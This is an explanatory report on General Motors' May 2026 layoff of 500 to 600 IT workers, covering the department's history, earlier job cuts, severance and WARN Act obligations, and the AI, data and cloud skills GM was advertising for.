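# General Motors' IT job cuts and AI hiring in May 2026

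## What does GM's IT department do, and which job cuts came before May 2026?

General Motors (GM) is an American carmaker based in Detroit. It designs, builds and sells trucks, crossovers and cars, mainly under the Buick, Cadillac, Chevrolet and GMC brands. It also sells software services for its vehicles and lends money to buyers. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with US regulators, GM and its joint ventures sold about 6.2 million vehicles that year, and GM sold more vehicles in the United States than any other carmaker. At the end of 2025, it had about 88,000 hourly workers and about 68,000 salaried (white-collar) workers.

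On 11 May 2026 GM began laying off about 500 to 600 salaried workers from its IT department, while still recruiting people to build AI, data and cloud systems. Over the previous fourteen years GM had expanded the department, split it and cut it back, and it had been cutting white-collar jobs since at least 2023.

### The IT department and the vehicle software teams

GM's IT department runs the software that the company's factories, dealers, accountants and designers use, along with the data centres behind it, and provides technical support when something breaks. Vehicle software is a different job, which involves writing the programs that run in GM's cars and the online services connected to them. Examples include Super Cruise, which lets a driver go hands-free on compatible roads, and OnStar, GM's connected-vehicle service.

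GM's Information Technology and Software & Services organisations are separate, though news reports often conflate them. In the cybersecurity section of its 2025 annual report, GM lists them separately, along with Product Development, and each of the three has senior managers on the board that oversees cyber risk.

In 2023, GM shut the IT operation at its centre in Chandler, Arizona, near Phoenix, but kept the vehicle software staff who worked there. Fox 10 Phoenix's *General Motors set to close Chandler IT center; 940 jobs gone* described most of the lost jobs as IT support for consumers, dealers and GM itself.

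GM called its Chandler site an "IT Innovation Center", but some of the people there wrote software for cars. The trade publication CIO Dive listed the centre's work as web technologies, applications for end users, dealer and factory systems, and vehicle technology. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about an "IT centre" or "software jobs" which staff GM cut.

Beyond routine support such as resetting passwords, the IT department also does work that helps shape the cars. Its developers have built simulations that stand in for crash and wind-tunnel tests, and an iPad app that lets a dealer's sales staff look up inventory and payment options. Both count as IT work because neither runs in a customer's vehicle.

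### From contractors to employees

GM has changed who does its IT work several times. In 1984 it bought Electronic Data Systems (EDS) and used it as an in-house IT department. It spun EDS off in 1996 and began spreading its outsourced work among more contractors in 2006. Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought EDS in 2008 and became GM's main IT vendor, with a $2 billion contract. CBS News' *New GM CIO Plans IT Hiring Binge In Detroit, Warren* described this history in 2012, when GM was about to change its approach again.

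The trigger seems to have been the failure of a crucial GM computer in 2011. Dan Akerson, then the chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the failure had appalled him. *General Motors wants to be the '$150 billion startup'* (Levin, 2013) recounts that he was shocked to find how much responsibility GM had given to outside vendors. In February 2012 Akerson hired Randy Mott as chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of IT. Mott came from HP, the vendor with the most to lose from the changes he then made at GM. He had earlier been CIO at Dell, after 22 years at Walmart.

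Contractors then did about 90% of GM's IT work and GM's own employees about 10%. Mott wanted to reverse those shares within about three years. He gave CBS News these figures, and *GM Poised to Hire Thousands as It Insources IT*, published by the technology jobs site Dice in September 2012, reports the same ones. It also says that GM would hire about 8,500 IT workers worldwide over three to five years, and that IBM, Capgemini and Wipro stood to lose work along with HP.

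GM's IT department grew quickly. Mott told *Fortune* in June 2013 that it had 5,900 staff, up from fewer than 1,500 (Levin, 2013, *For GM, software is a savior*). More than 2,500 of the new employees, over half of the increase, had come from HP, so many of them had probably already worked on GM's systems before changing employer. Mott was also reducing 23 data centres, many of them run by vendors, to two that GM would run itself. The department kept growing after the interview. *GM lays off 325 workers in closure of Georgia tech center*, a *Detroit News* report (Ballentine, 2025), says it had about 1,400 employees in 2012 and 10,000 in 2015.

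In addition to his arguments about cost and control, Mott complained that about three-quarters of GM's IT effort went into keeping existing systems running and only a quarter into anything new. He wanted roughly the opposite. He expected some jobs to disappear, including those of people who reset passwords, since an online tool could do it, and he planned to move the resources into writing software. Automating routine support work was therefore part of the plan for the department from the beginning, a decade before companies had chatbots to do it, so the loss of IT support jobs at GM is not a new effect of AI.

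GM opened four innovation centres for the new staff, in Warren, Michigan, near its headquarters; Austin, Texas; Roswell, Georgia, outside Atlanta; and Chandler, Arizona. It recruited graduates from 40 universities, eight to ten for each centre. Sources differ slightly on when the centres opened. *Friends of Computer Science*, a UT Austin Computer Science newsletter, reported in December 2012 that two were open and two were to come. Six months later, Mott described all four as open, but CIO Dive dated the Arizona facility to 2014. The Arizona team may have started work before its building was ready.

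### The 2021 split, and who runs IT now

Mott's retirement became public on 2 November 2021. Eight days later GM split his department in two, as it announced in *GM Restructures Global IT to Drive Revenue Growth* (2021).

Fred Killeen, the department's chief technology officer since 2005, became CIO and took charge of Global IT, the back-office half. He reported to Mary Barra, GM's chair and chief executive. Stacy Lynett took charge of Digital Business Software, which was to develop software for customers. She reported to Edward Kummer, a former Nordstrom and Disney executive, who reported to GM's president, Mark Reuss. GM had announced Kummer's appointment as chief digital officer a month earlier in *GM Names Edward Kummer as Chief Digital Officer* (2021).

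GM said it made the change because it wanted $20 billion to $25 billion a year in revenue from software-enabled services by 2030, and software for sale needed a different kind of team from software for internal use. Killeen's team would handle "how software enables the business", while for Lynett's team "software is the business". Computer Weekly's *General Motors restructures IT to develop $25bn software business* described the change as part of an effort by many carmakers to follow Tesla, which had used software to distinguish its cars.

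The division between IT and other work was less clear than the slogans suggested. Lynett's job also included the systems that dealers use, which are hard to classify as anything but IT. When GM closed the Arizona centre two years later, the IT work it cut included support for dealers.

GM also reorganised the customer-facing half. In 2023 it created Software & Services under Michael Abbott, who had come from Apple. GM's annual report for that year described the newly created unit as the first to bring all the company's software capabilities together. By early 2024 the digital services team was part of it. Kummer then resigned, as Digital Commerce 360 (2024) reported on 1 April, and GM split the digital services team among other parts of the company. In a company memo obtained by the trade publication WardsAuto, GM gave the reason as better "consistency with revenue-generating, software and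 marketing functions".

Global IT is the half relevant to the May 2026 cuts, and its leadership is harder to trace. Killeen has retired. *Fred Killeen*, a profile from Oakland University in Michigan, whose engineering school he has advised, describes his final post as running GM's IT strategy, infrastructure and operations across 27 countries. GM's annual reports do not identify his successor or that person's manager, and the lists of executive officers in the reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 include no head of IT.

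The lists had no head of IT even before Sterling Anderson became chief product officer in 2025 and reorganised much of GM's technology leadership, so the absence does not suggest that IT was demoted under him. Under the 2021 arrangement, the CIO reported to Barra, but it is unclear whether that was still true in May 2026.

### Two IT centres close

GM closed the Arizona centre first, and abruptly. In February 2022, the City of Chandler announced in *GM to grow workforce at IT Innovation Center in Chandler, Arizona* that GM would add several hundred software jobs there that year to a staff of more than 1,000. ABC15's *General Motors to lay off more than 900 employees* reported that on 23 August 2023 GM notified the state of 936 layoffs at the site. GM gave the notice under the WARN Act, the US law that requires 60 days' notice of some large layoffs and plant closings.

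GM spokesperson Kevin Kelly said the company wanted to align its innovation centres and IT resources. He called the Chandler centre redundant because GM had three others, whose employees were to take over its work. GM said laid-off workers could apply for other jobs in the company and some would get severance pay.

Roswell, one of the three, stayed open for two more years. Georgia's governor had welcomed the centre in 2013 as a "major economic development" win. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *GM’s metro Atlanta tech center will close, costing 350 jobs* (2025) reported that on 27 October 2025 GM laid off 325 of the centre's roughly 900 workers and confirmed that the site would close by the end of the year. According to the state filing that WSB-TV described, operations at the office ended the same day, and most of the jobs were to end on 12 December. Some of the roughly 575 remaining workers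 would stay on staff until mid-2026, and GM would offer others a transfer or remote work, depending on their skills.

Kelly gave much the same explanation as he had for Arizona, saying that GM was "unifying our technical teams in targeted hubs for better collaboration." Ballentine, however, wrote that most of the cuts fell on IT workers and called this a trend across industries as AI becomes more advanced. Georgia CEO's *General Motors Plans To Shutter Georgia IT Center, Eliminate 300 Jobs* (2025), a summary of a *Detroit Free Press* report, described most of the centre's jobs as the kind of IT support that companies nationwide aim to reduce as technology advances. These remarks about the industry are plausible, but they are not evidence of why GM closed the centre, and GM's own statement did not mention AI.

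By the end of 2025, GM had closed two of the four centres it had opened for Mott's programme. The Austin and Warren centres remained, and GM also had IT staff in Mountain View, Seattle and Toronto.

### The other salaried cuts

The two closures were part of a longer series of cuts to GM's office staff, most of them outside IT. In the largest, about 5,000 white-collar workers accepted buyouts in April 2023, meaning GM paid them to leave voluntarily, and the company cut about 1,000 more jobs in November 2024 (Michigan Public, 2024). In October 2025, GM closed its Hydrotec fuel cell programme and cut more than 200 computer-aided design (CAD) engineers in Warren, whose jobs Kelly described to WardsAuto as "CAD execution roles".

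| Date | Jobs | Unit | GM's reason, or the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 500 | Salaried staff | Separate from the buyouts |
| April 2023 | about 5,000 buyouts | White-collar staff | GM said that enough people had accepted to avoid layoffs |
| August 2023 | about 200 | Engineers, Warren | GM expected the vast majority to take other jobs in the company |
| August 2023 | 936 | IT centre, Chandler | Site redundant beside three other centres |
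| August 2024 | over 1,000 | Software & Services | Fell on the software and services organisation, not on IT |
| November 2024 | about 1,000 | Salaried staff | GM was then cutting $2 billion from its fixed costs |
| October 2025 | undisclosed | Hydrotec | End of the hydrogen fuel cell programme |
| October 2025 | over 200 | CAD engineers, Warren | Restructuring to strengthen core design engineering |
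| October 2025 | 325 | IT centre, Roswell | Bringing technical teams together in fewer places |

The reasons for these cuts mostly concerned sites, structure and cost. The CAD engineers' layoffs come closest to what GM would do in May 2026, because Kelly explained them in terms of the skills the company needed: fewer people to execute designs, and a stronger group to work out the underlying architecture. In a skills swap, a company lays off people with one set of skills while hiring people with another, but Kelly's statement to WardsAuto covered only the layoffs.

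Some of the numbers also overstate how many people left. A buyout is voluntary, and most of the 200 Warren engineers affected in August 2023 were due to move to other work at GM. The Arizona and Georgia closures were closer to ordinary layoffs and together accounted for about 1,260 jobs, nearly all in IT.

### How far the salaried workforce fell

GM publishes its headcount once a year. The figures below come from its annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

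| At 31 December | Salaried, worldwide | Salaried, US | Hourly, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 76,000 | 53,000 | 87,000 |
| 2024 | 72,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| 2025 | 68,000 | 47,000 | 88,000 |

GM's salaried workforce shrank by 8,000 people in two years, or 10.5%. The company rounds its headcounts to the nearest thousand, so the actual decline could be from about 9% to 12%. The decline in the United States was slightly steeper, at 11%. The number of hourly workers rose slightly over the same period.

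The cuts in the earlier table don't account for the full fall of 8,000 jobs. Those with known numbers in 2024 and 2025 add up to only about 2,500, less than a third of the total. The 5,000 buyouts of April 2023 came before the first of these counts, so they are not part of the fall.

Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, accounts for some of the remainder. GM included Cruise's employees in its counts for 2023 and 2024. It stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024 and began winding the operation down two months later, merging Cruise's technical work with its own. The 10.5% therefore includes people who lost their jobs at Cruise, though they didn't work in GM's back offices. The rest presumably left in smaller cuts that the press didn't report, or resigned or retired and weren't replaced.

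GM does not disclose the size of its IT department. When Ballentine asked in October 2025, Kelly declined to give the number "for competitive reasons." Reports said the 500 to 600 people laid off in May 2026 made up more than 10% of the department. If so, it had fewer than about 6,000 employees, compared with 10,000 in 2015. Not all of the difference is lost jobs, because the 2021 split moved an unknown number of IT staff into Lynett's team.

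## What happened on 11 May 2026, and what were the laid-off workers owed?

On the morning of Monday 11 May 2026, GM managers began telling people in the IT department that the company was laying them off. Bloomberg's *GM to Cut Hundreds of White Collar Workers in IT Overhaul* (2026), the first report of the cuts, was online by 12:46 p.m. Detroit time.

Bloomberg got the number of jobs, 500 to 600, and the timing of the notices from people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because it was private. GM confirmed to Bloomberg that it was eliminating some jobs. The company doesn't seem to have announced the layoffs on its own initiative, and its comments that day were replies to reporters.

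GM's main reply was a three-sentence emailed statement, which The Autopian's *General Motors Is ‘Transforming’ Its IT Department* printed in full. GM said it was transforming its IT organisation "to better position the company for the future" and had "made the difficult decision to eliminate certain roles globally". It thanked the affected employees and promised to support them. The statement doesn't give the number of jobs cut, list the sites or describe the jobs. It also doesn't mention AI, skills or costs, so the reasons in that day's headlines must have come from somewhere else. On 12 May, GM declined to discuss AI's role in the cuts and referred back to the statement, according to CNBC's *Laid-off GM employees tell of ominous email, severance and role of AI*.

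### Did GM confirm the number?

Journalists who contacted GM on the same day got different answers. Jackie Charniga of the *Detroit Free Press* wrote at 2:23 p.m. that GM had confirmed it was laying off 500 to 600 IT workers, in Michigan and elsewhere, to reorganise around different skills and reduce overlap. The next morning, a user of the forum Democratic Underground copied the opening of her article into a post (mahatmakanejeeves (2026), in *GM laying off hundreds of IT workers globally*). Four hours after Charniga's report, the columnist Eric Starkman also wrote that GM had confirmed the cuts, which he put at "as many as 600" (Starkman (2026), in *Wake Up Detroit, Mary Barra's Just Not That Into You*).

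The Autopian, which also heard from GM directly, wrote that the company hadn't disclosed how many jobs it was cutting. *GM cuts 500-600 salaried IT roles in global cost and workforce review* (Mishra, 2026, in the trade publication Just Auto) reported that GM had acknowledged the layoffs without confirming a number.

Both versions could be accurate. Charniga had spoken to or heard from GM's spokesman, Kevin Kelly, whom she cited as saying that the cuts covered GM's operations worldwide. He may have accepted the figure when she put it to him, while other reporters got only the email. But Bloomberg had already published exactly the same range, and a company volunteering its own layoff total would presumably know it more precisely than to within a hundred people. GM probably just did not correct Bloomberg's range. Starkman's column adds little evidence that GM confirmed the figure, since it appeared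 after the *Free Press* article and he may have taken the point from there.

GM confirmed to the *Free Press* that the cuts included jobs at its Global Technical Center in Warren, but it wouldn't confirm any other location or say how many jobs were lost in Michigan. It also didn't tell The Autopian which regions would lose the most jobs.

### How large was the cut?

Most outlets repeated the range of 500 to 600. CNBC attributed it to one unnamed person at GM, who looks like a second source but could have been among the people who talked to Bloomberg. Other outlets gave only the top of the range. American Machinist's *GM Cuts Hundreds of IT Jobs* put "an estimated 600" under its headline but warned in the article that nobody knew the exact total. The Next Web titled its article *GM is firing 600 IT workers and hiring AI engineers*.

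Only the figure "over 600" conflicts with Bloomberg's range, in which 600 is the maximum. It appeared in an Outlook Business summary that credited the technology site TechCrunch. Outlook Business also wrote that GM had cut "more than 10%" of its IT workforce, and the "more than" may have been carried over from the percentage to the headcount in the retelling. Bloomberg's range is the better figure to use because Bloomberg described where it came from and CNBC's source matched it.

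The estimate that the department had fewer than 6,000 people before the cut is based on that percentage (600 ÷ 0.10 = 6,000). If GM laid off only 500, the upper limit is 5,000. Neither calculation gives a lower limit, and nobody has publicly explained how they got the percentage. Still, a figure just under 6,000 is plausible, since the department was about that size in 2013, early in Mott's hiring programme.

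The cut was small relative to the whole company. GM had 68,000 salaried workers, so 600 jobs were about 0.9% of them and 500 were about 0.7%. Even if all the jobs were in the United States, they made up at most 1.3% of GM's salaried workers there. Some news reports gave misleading totals for GM's workforce. The Autopian wrote that GM employed nearly 100,000 people, and The Next Web used roughly 163,000, which matches the count for the end of 2023. The hourly and salaried workers in GM's latest annual report add up to about 156,000.

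The Next Web also reported that GM's shares fell 4% after the announcement. The layoffs probably weren't the reason, given how few people they involved.

### Austin and Warren

CNBC's source at GM said the lost jobs were largely in Austin, Texas, and Warren, Michigan. Several other outlets named the same two cities, but Mishra and Quartz (2026) credited CNBC, and American Machinist and Carscoops gave no separate source. The evidence for Austin may therefore come from one anonymous person, whereas GM confirmed that Warren was affected.

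The claim is still plausible, because Austin and Warren were the two innovation centres left after GM closed Chandler and Roswell, and GM would have had trouble cutting a tenth of its IT staff without cutting at both. GM had offered some Roswell workers transfers when it closed their office less than seven months earlier. Nobody has reported whether any who transferred lost their new jobs in May.

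The number of jobs cut outside the United States is unknown. GM used the word "globally", Kelly said the same to the *Free Press*, and Carscoops mentioned cuts at offices abroad, but none of them named a country. About 21,000 of GM's salaried workers were outside the US at the end of 2025.

Starkman saw GM's silence about Warren as part of a larger retreat from Detroit. He argued that GM's centre of gravity was moving to Silicon Valley, and pointed to senior marketing and finance executives who live in the San Francisco Bay Area. He may be right about the executives, but the May layoffs are weak evidence of a retreat from Detroit, because GM apparently cut heavily in Texas as well and refused to give numbers for any site.

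### What the workers described

The fullest account of how GM delivered the news comes from two laid-off workers who spoke to CNBC anonymously because they feared for their job prospects. They described an email about a 15-minute virtual meeting at an odd time. Human resources delivered a scripted message, and then the meeting ended. "No appreciation or empathy. No questions. Nothing," said one, a data analyst who had been at GM for more than ten years.

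GM had handled some earlier layoffs worse. When it cut its Software & Services staff in August 2024, Quartz reported that several people found out because their email had stopped working, and one engineer because his badge no longer opened the door. In October 2025, managers called some staff into a Slack channel at around 7 a.m., shortly before laying them off, according to Bloomberg's *GM Cuts Hundreds of Salaried Workers as Part of Profit Push* (2025).

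The second worker who talked to CNBC, a veteran programmer and data scientist, said GM was going to push AI "for everyday work and everything else". The worker agreed that AI could make a programmer much more productive, but thought it didn't help people who didn't know the business. The worker had spent months using AI and learning more about it, trying to do what GM seemed to want from the team. Both workers said GM had encouraged them to use AI more and that their units had recently been restructured.

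The data scientist's story doesn't fit easily with a simple account in which GM kept the people who took up AI and dismissed those who didn't. But it's one person's description of their own efforts. A manager might have rated those efforts differently, or GM might have cut the whole team without looking at individuals. Laid-off workers can describe the meeting and the paperwork well, but they usually can't know how the company drew up the list.

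Two people are also a tiny sample of the 500 to 600 laid off, and both worked with data. Someone who ran servers or answered support calls may have had a very different experience. CNBC's sources did say the cuts affected people at many levels of seniority, so GM doesn't seem to have targeted only new recruits or only its longest-serving staff.

American Machinist went further than the workers, inferring from their remarks about using AI that GM would rely on it more widely for data work after the cuts. GM could well do that, but the fact that workers were encouraged to use AI is not much evidence that it has replaced anyone.

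The Autopian found more than a dozen Reddit users who wrote that GM had laid off them or someone they knew. Most seemed surprised. These accounts are weaker evidence than CNBC's, because The Autopian described the users only as people who claimed to be employees, and because anyone who expected the news, or was content to take the money and leave, had less reason to post.

### Severance, and what workers had to sign

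US federal law doesn't require private employers to pay severance, so what GM's laid-off workers could expect depended mainly on the company's own programme. GM confirmed to The Autopian that they would get severance, with its length and amount based on how long each person had worked there.

Workers with one to four years at GM would get two months of severance, according to an overview that GM sent to affected employees and CNBC saw. The amount rose with service to four months at eight years and a maximum of six months at twelve. The data analyst with more than a decade at the company would have been due between four and six months.

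GM also offered a lump sum of $2,000 to $6,000 towards health care, counselling through Lyra, a mental health company, and help finding a new job through LHH, an outplacement firm. Workers lost any unused vacation or sick leave unless state law prevented it. California, where GM had some IT staff, is one state that protects earned vacation, treating it as wages that an employer can't take back.

To collect the benefits, workers had to sign a release agreement and return any company car and equipment. Workers who sign such a release typically give up the right to sue the employer over the job or the way it ended. A worker who thought GM had treated them unlawfully therefore had to weigh a possible claim against several months' pay.

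Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, a 1990 federal law, an employer that wants workers aged 40 or over to waive age discrimination claims in a group layoff must give them 45 days to consider the offer and seven days after signing to change their minds. It must also give them a list of the job titles and ages of the people it selected for the layoff and of those in the same unit it did not select. If GM sought such waivers, these lists would be better evidence of which jobs it cut than its statements to the press.

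### Did GM have to give 60 days' notice?

The WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' written notice to the workers, the state and the local government. It does not require severance. An employer that fails to give this notice can owe each worker back pay and benefits for up to 60 days.

The Act defines a mass layoff by the cuts at a single site within 30 days, not by the total across the company. A layoff qualifies if the employer cuts at least 500 workers at the site, or at least 50 who make up at least 33% of its staff, such as 50 people from an office of 150. Part-time workers don't count in either test. A company can therefore lay off 500 to 600 people across several large sites without owing anyone notice.

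The Warren campus is so large that a cut of a few hundred jobs there would meet neither test. More than 21,000 people worked there in August 2024, Quartz reported at the time. A third of that is about 7,000, more than ten times the number of people GM laid off worldwide. The campus has probably lost staff since then, but it would have had to shrink to about 1,800 people for a cut of 600 to reach 33%. GM could have met the 500-worker test only if nearly all of the lost jobs had been at Warren, which is very unlikely because Austin was the other main site and some of the jobs were abroad. In August 2024, by contrast, GM laid off about 600 people at Warren alone, enough to meet the 500-worker test.

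Employers can't avoid the Act's thresholds just by spreading a layoff over several weeks, because cuts at the same site within 90 days generally count together unless they had separate causes. This rule doesn't help the Warren workers much, because the October 2025 cut of more than 200 salaried staff there came over six months before the May layoffs.

GM could have owed notice at Warren for a much smaller cut if it had closed a whole IT function there. The Act's definition of a plant closing includes shutting down a single "operating unit" within a site, if at least 50 people lose their jobs. The 20,000 other people on the campus would not have affected whether notice was due. GM's phrase "certain roles" suggests that it only cut some jobs from each team, but the phrase is too vague to be sure.

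It is harder to tell whether the Austin cut counts as a mass layoff, because GM hasn't published the number of staff at its centre there. A cut of a few hundred could easily be a third of the staff at a smaller site. The table shows how small the site would have to be for a given cut to qualify.

| Workers cut at one site | Mass layoff if the site had |
|---|---|
| 100 | 303 staff or fewer |
| 200 | 606 staff or fewer |
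| 300 | 909 staff or fewer |
| 400 | 1,212 staff or fewer |
| 500 or more | any number of staff |

Of the closed centres, Roswell had roughly 900 workers and Chandler more than 1,000. If Austin was about the same size, GM would have owed notice there once it cut around 300 people, or half of the layoff or a little more. That is possible if the cuts were concentrated in two cities. If Austin was twice as large, or took only a third of the cuts, GM probably owed no notice.

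Public records fit the conclusion about Warren. If the jobs ended on 11 May, a 60-day notice was due by 12 March. The Upjohn Institute, a research organisation that tracks Michigan's WARN filings, reports in *Michigan layoff notices show continued pressure in EV supply chain, higher education* (2026) that employers in the state filed seven notices in the first quarter of 2026, covering just over 540 workers. It mentions no GM notice for that quarter.

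GM could also have given notice on 11 May itself and kept people on the payroll for another 60 days, in which case the filing would fall in the second quarter. The Upjohn Institute's *Interactive tracking for Michigan layoffs* counts seven companies that filed in that quarter, with 1,677 jobs in total. The six it names account for 1,583 of those jobs, which leaves 94 at the unnamed seventh. That company is unlikely to be GM at Warren, because the institute lists the companies that announced layoffs in Wayne, Oakland and Macomb counties, the area that includes Warren, as Spirit Airlines, Fifth Third Bank and the conveyor company Daifuku. The tracker does cover GM in its account of the third quarter, which includes 350 workers whom GM planned to lay off in Lansing while it refitted its plants.

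The missing notice doesn't mean that GM broke the law, because GM didn't have to file one if the Warren cuts fell below the thresholds. Michigan has no stricter law of its own. It's unclear whether GM filed a notice for Austin. If it did, the notice should be in the dataset that the City of Austin's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Notices* (2023) describes, which contains Texas employers' notices for the current year.

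Under the WARN Act, an employer that owes back pay for notice it did not give can subtract voluntary payments it has already made, but only if they were unconditional. GM's severance was conditional on a signature. A worker who signed would probably have given up any WARN claim, while one who refused would have kept it in full.

### Laws on layoffs and AI

The WARN Act doesn't require employers to say whether AI contributed to a layoff, so GM could have left AI out even if it had filed notices covering every worker it laid off. In most of the United States, employers can dismiss people for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise illegal, and replacing them with people who have different skills is a lawful reason.

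Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its WARN form whether technological innovation or automation contributed to their layoffs. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a case like GM's. If a company lays off a database administrator and hires someone to build AI models, AI has changed what the company wants but hasn't necessarily taken over the administrator's work. GM could have reported 600 AI-related layoffs or none, depending on how the question was worded.

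The Next Web contrasted GM's freedom to make the cuts with the law in China, where it said courts had ruled that an employer can't dismiss someone solely because AI can do the job. It named no court or case, so it's hard to tell how widely the rulings apply. The comparison is also weaker than The Next Web suggested, because GM never said AI had taken over the laid-off workers' work.

Chinese law gives more protection than US law to workers whose skills no longer suit their employer. Under Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law, before dismissing someone as not up to the job, an employer must train them or move them to another post, and can go ahead only if they still can't do the work. US law did not require GM to retrain its data scientist, or anyone else in the IT department, before laying them off.

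## Which skills was GM hiring for, and did the openings match the cuts?

GM's statement of 11 May did not describe the people it still wanted to hire. The list of skills in news reports came from one unnamed person who spoke to TechCrunch. According to The American Bazaar (2026), this person said GM was still filling IT jobs and especially wanted skills in AI-native development, data engineering and analytics, and cloud engineering. The person also listed building AI agents and models, writing prompts, and setting up new ways of working with AI. Outlook Business took its list from the same TechCrunch report, so it isn't a second source.

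GM's own job advertisements are better evidence, and they mostly support the list. Many of the advertised jobs combined three or four of the skills on it.

Traditional IT work is largely keeping existing systems running. In March 2026, General Motors advertised for an *IT Systems Engineer* in Austin to keep a group of communications systems secure and stable, including GM's Heritage Archive and its survey and search applications. A 2024 GM ad on UNC Charlotte's jobs board was for a *Sr. Cybersecurity Engineer* to check security controls on everything from mainframes to the cloud. GM was therefore still recruiting for traditional work two months before the cuts, and that work already included some cloud computing.

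### AI-native development

AI-native development means building software around AI models and AI coding tools from the start. Suppose a factory manager needs a spare part. In an older system, the manager might fill in a spreadsheet, a small script called a macro would add up the cost, and someone would email the result to an approver. In an AI-native system, a model could read the request in the manager's own words, look up the part and prepare the order for a person to approve. The engineer spends less time writing rules in advance and more time deciding what the model may do and catching its mistakes.

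GM wanted people to carry out this kind of conversion. General Motors' *Lead AI Software Engineer* placed the job on the "software and core IT side" of the company's transformation. The person hired would replace work that depended on spreadsheets, macros and manual routing, redesigning each process before automating it. General Motors' *Senior AI Software Engineer* was for a more experienced person, who would also move work from Microsoft 365 to Google's cloud and add steps where a human had to check the AI's output.

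Much of this is ordinary software engineering. Both jobs involved testing code, controlling access to data, writing documentation and connecting HR and IT support systems, all of which a good IT programmer would have done before. The new part is working with a component that can give different answers to the same question.

The other half of AI-native development is programmers' own use of AI tools. General Motors advertised for a *Staff Software Engineer, AI for Developer Productivity* to build such tools for the teams that write embedded software, the programs that run on a vehicle's own computers. The opening is evidence of what GM's vehicle software teams wanted, but provides little evidence about the IT department.

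### Data engineering and analytics

A data engineer builds pipelines, which are programs that collect data from many systems, clean it and store it in a form other people can use. A traditional database administrator keeps each database running and backed up, while a data engineer combines the data so that people can answer questions that require more than one database.

For example, according to General Motors' *Senior Data Engineer*, the company wanted to use warranty claims and repair orders to find out which repairs kept customers' vehicles at dealers the longest and which parts shortages caused the worst delays.

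Analytics is the work of answering such questions. Traditionally, a manager asks an analyst, who writes a database query and turns the result into a report. In its *Staff AI Engineer* posting, General Motors sought someone to build a system that lets staff ask questions in plain language, without knowing how the database is arranged. The system would draw on repair data and on telematics, the data that cars send back to GM. Analysts would still have to handle questions the system got wrong, but they would probably get fewer routine requests.

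Data engineering is the least novel skill on the list. The Senior Data Engineer job didn't require any AI experience. GM's demand for data specialists isn't new either. More than ten years before the layoffs, Fortune (2015) listed data scientists among the IT workers the company wanted.

The two laid-off workers who spoke to CNBC were a data analyst and a data scientist, so GM was cutting and hiring in the same broad field. If GM laid them off because of their skills, it must have considered something more specific than job titles, such as experience with particular tools. Otherwise, it laid them off for another reason, such as their pay or team.

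### Cloud engineering

Cloud engineers run software on computers that a company rents from a provider such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. They write code that orders computing power when a program needs it and restarts the program if it fails, whereas traditional administrators install, update and repair servers. For GM, renting computers partly reverses Mott's programme, which concentrated the company's computing in two data centres of its own.

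General Motors' *Staff Software Engineer, Cloud Platform* advertised a job building shared tools on Nova, a cloud platform that supports OnStar, GM's energy business and its services for fleet customers. The tools would let other GM programmers run their software without managing the underlying machines. Nova serves customers and vehicles, so this job probably wasn't in the department GM had cut. The Senior AI Software Engineer ad is better evidence that IT needed cloud skills, because it required detailed knowledge of several Google cloud services.

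In its ad for a *Software Engineering Manager*, which closed on 18 August 2026, GM summarised its direction as "SaaS First, Cloud First, AI First". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that a vendor runs and a customer rents. A department that rents more of its software needs fewer people to write and maintain its own, even if it uses no AI. The advertised job was fairly traditional, and involved leading an established team that looked after the systems dealers use to order parts and track inventory.

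### Agent and model development

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multistep tasks with little human direction. General Motors sought an *AI Agent Engineer* to build agents for office staff and connect them to its document stores, collaboration tools and ticketing systems, which track requests for help. If an employee couldn't connect to the company network, an agent might search past tickets, try the usual fix and call a technician if that failed. In a traditional IT department, a technician does most of those steps.

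GM also wanted agents for engineering work. Its *Agentic Data Engineer* opening was for an expert who would build agents to monitor vehicle design data for anomalies, look for the cause and recommend a correction. In some cases the agents would also make the correction, working with GM's engineers.

Model development involves choosing the data, training the model and testing whether its predictions are accurate, which is a different job from building agents. General Motors' *Staff Data Engineer* role combined designing machine learning models with building pipelines and cloud systems, so it covered three of the reported skills.

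The American Bazaar inferred from the list that GM wanted people who could train models, rather than people who only used AI to get more done. That seems only partly right for the IT department. The Lead and Senior AI Software Engineers would mostly connect existing models, such as Google's Gemini, to GM's systems. Training models seems to have been a bigger part of the work on self-driving cars.

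### Prompt engineering

Prompt engineering means writing and testing the instructions given to a model. A prompt for sorting warranty claims might tell the model to extract the part number, answer "unknown" if there isn't one, and send expensive claims to a person. Unlike traditional code, a model may not follow its instructions exactly, so the engineer has to try the prompt on many real claims to see where it fails.

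The Next Web reported that GM was hiring "prompt specialists", but prompt engineering was one requirement among many in GM's ads. AI Agent Engineer applicants needed a solid understanding of it and several years of programming or AI work. The Senior AI Software Engineer ad described the job as more than "just building prompts". Prompt writing is probably the easiest of the five skills for a working programmer to learn, so the need for it is a poor reason by itself to replace one.

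### Eighty-three openings

On the day of the layoffs, The Autopian counted 83 open IT positions worldwide on GM's careers site. That was equal to about 17% of the jobs cut if GM laid off 500 people, or 14% if it laid off 600.

The comparison makes a one-for-one replacement in May look unlikely. But GM could have swapped skills without replacing every job, and it could have opened more jobs later. One ad can also cover several hires, and a company may never fill some of the jobs it advertises.

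Some of the openings were unrelated to the layoffs. A department of 5,000 people that loses 5% of them a year through resignations and retirements has to hire 250 a year to stay the same size. If each vacancy takes four months to fill, about 83 will be open at any time. These rates are only illustrative, but at those rates GM could have had about 83 openings without changing the skills it wanted.

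Several of GM's AI and data jobs were open before the cuts. The Muse's *AI Agent Engineer*, a copy of that ad on a jobs site, is dated 14 April 2026. GM was still advertising the job in June, which could mean it was hard to fill or that GM wanted several people. General Motors (2026) posted a data engineer job on 6 February and another on 19 March. GM may already have been planning the layoffs when it posted these jobs, but it wasn't filling vacancies the layoffs had created.

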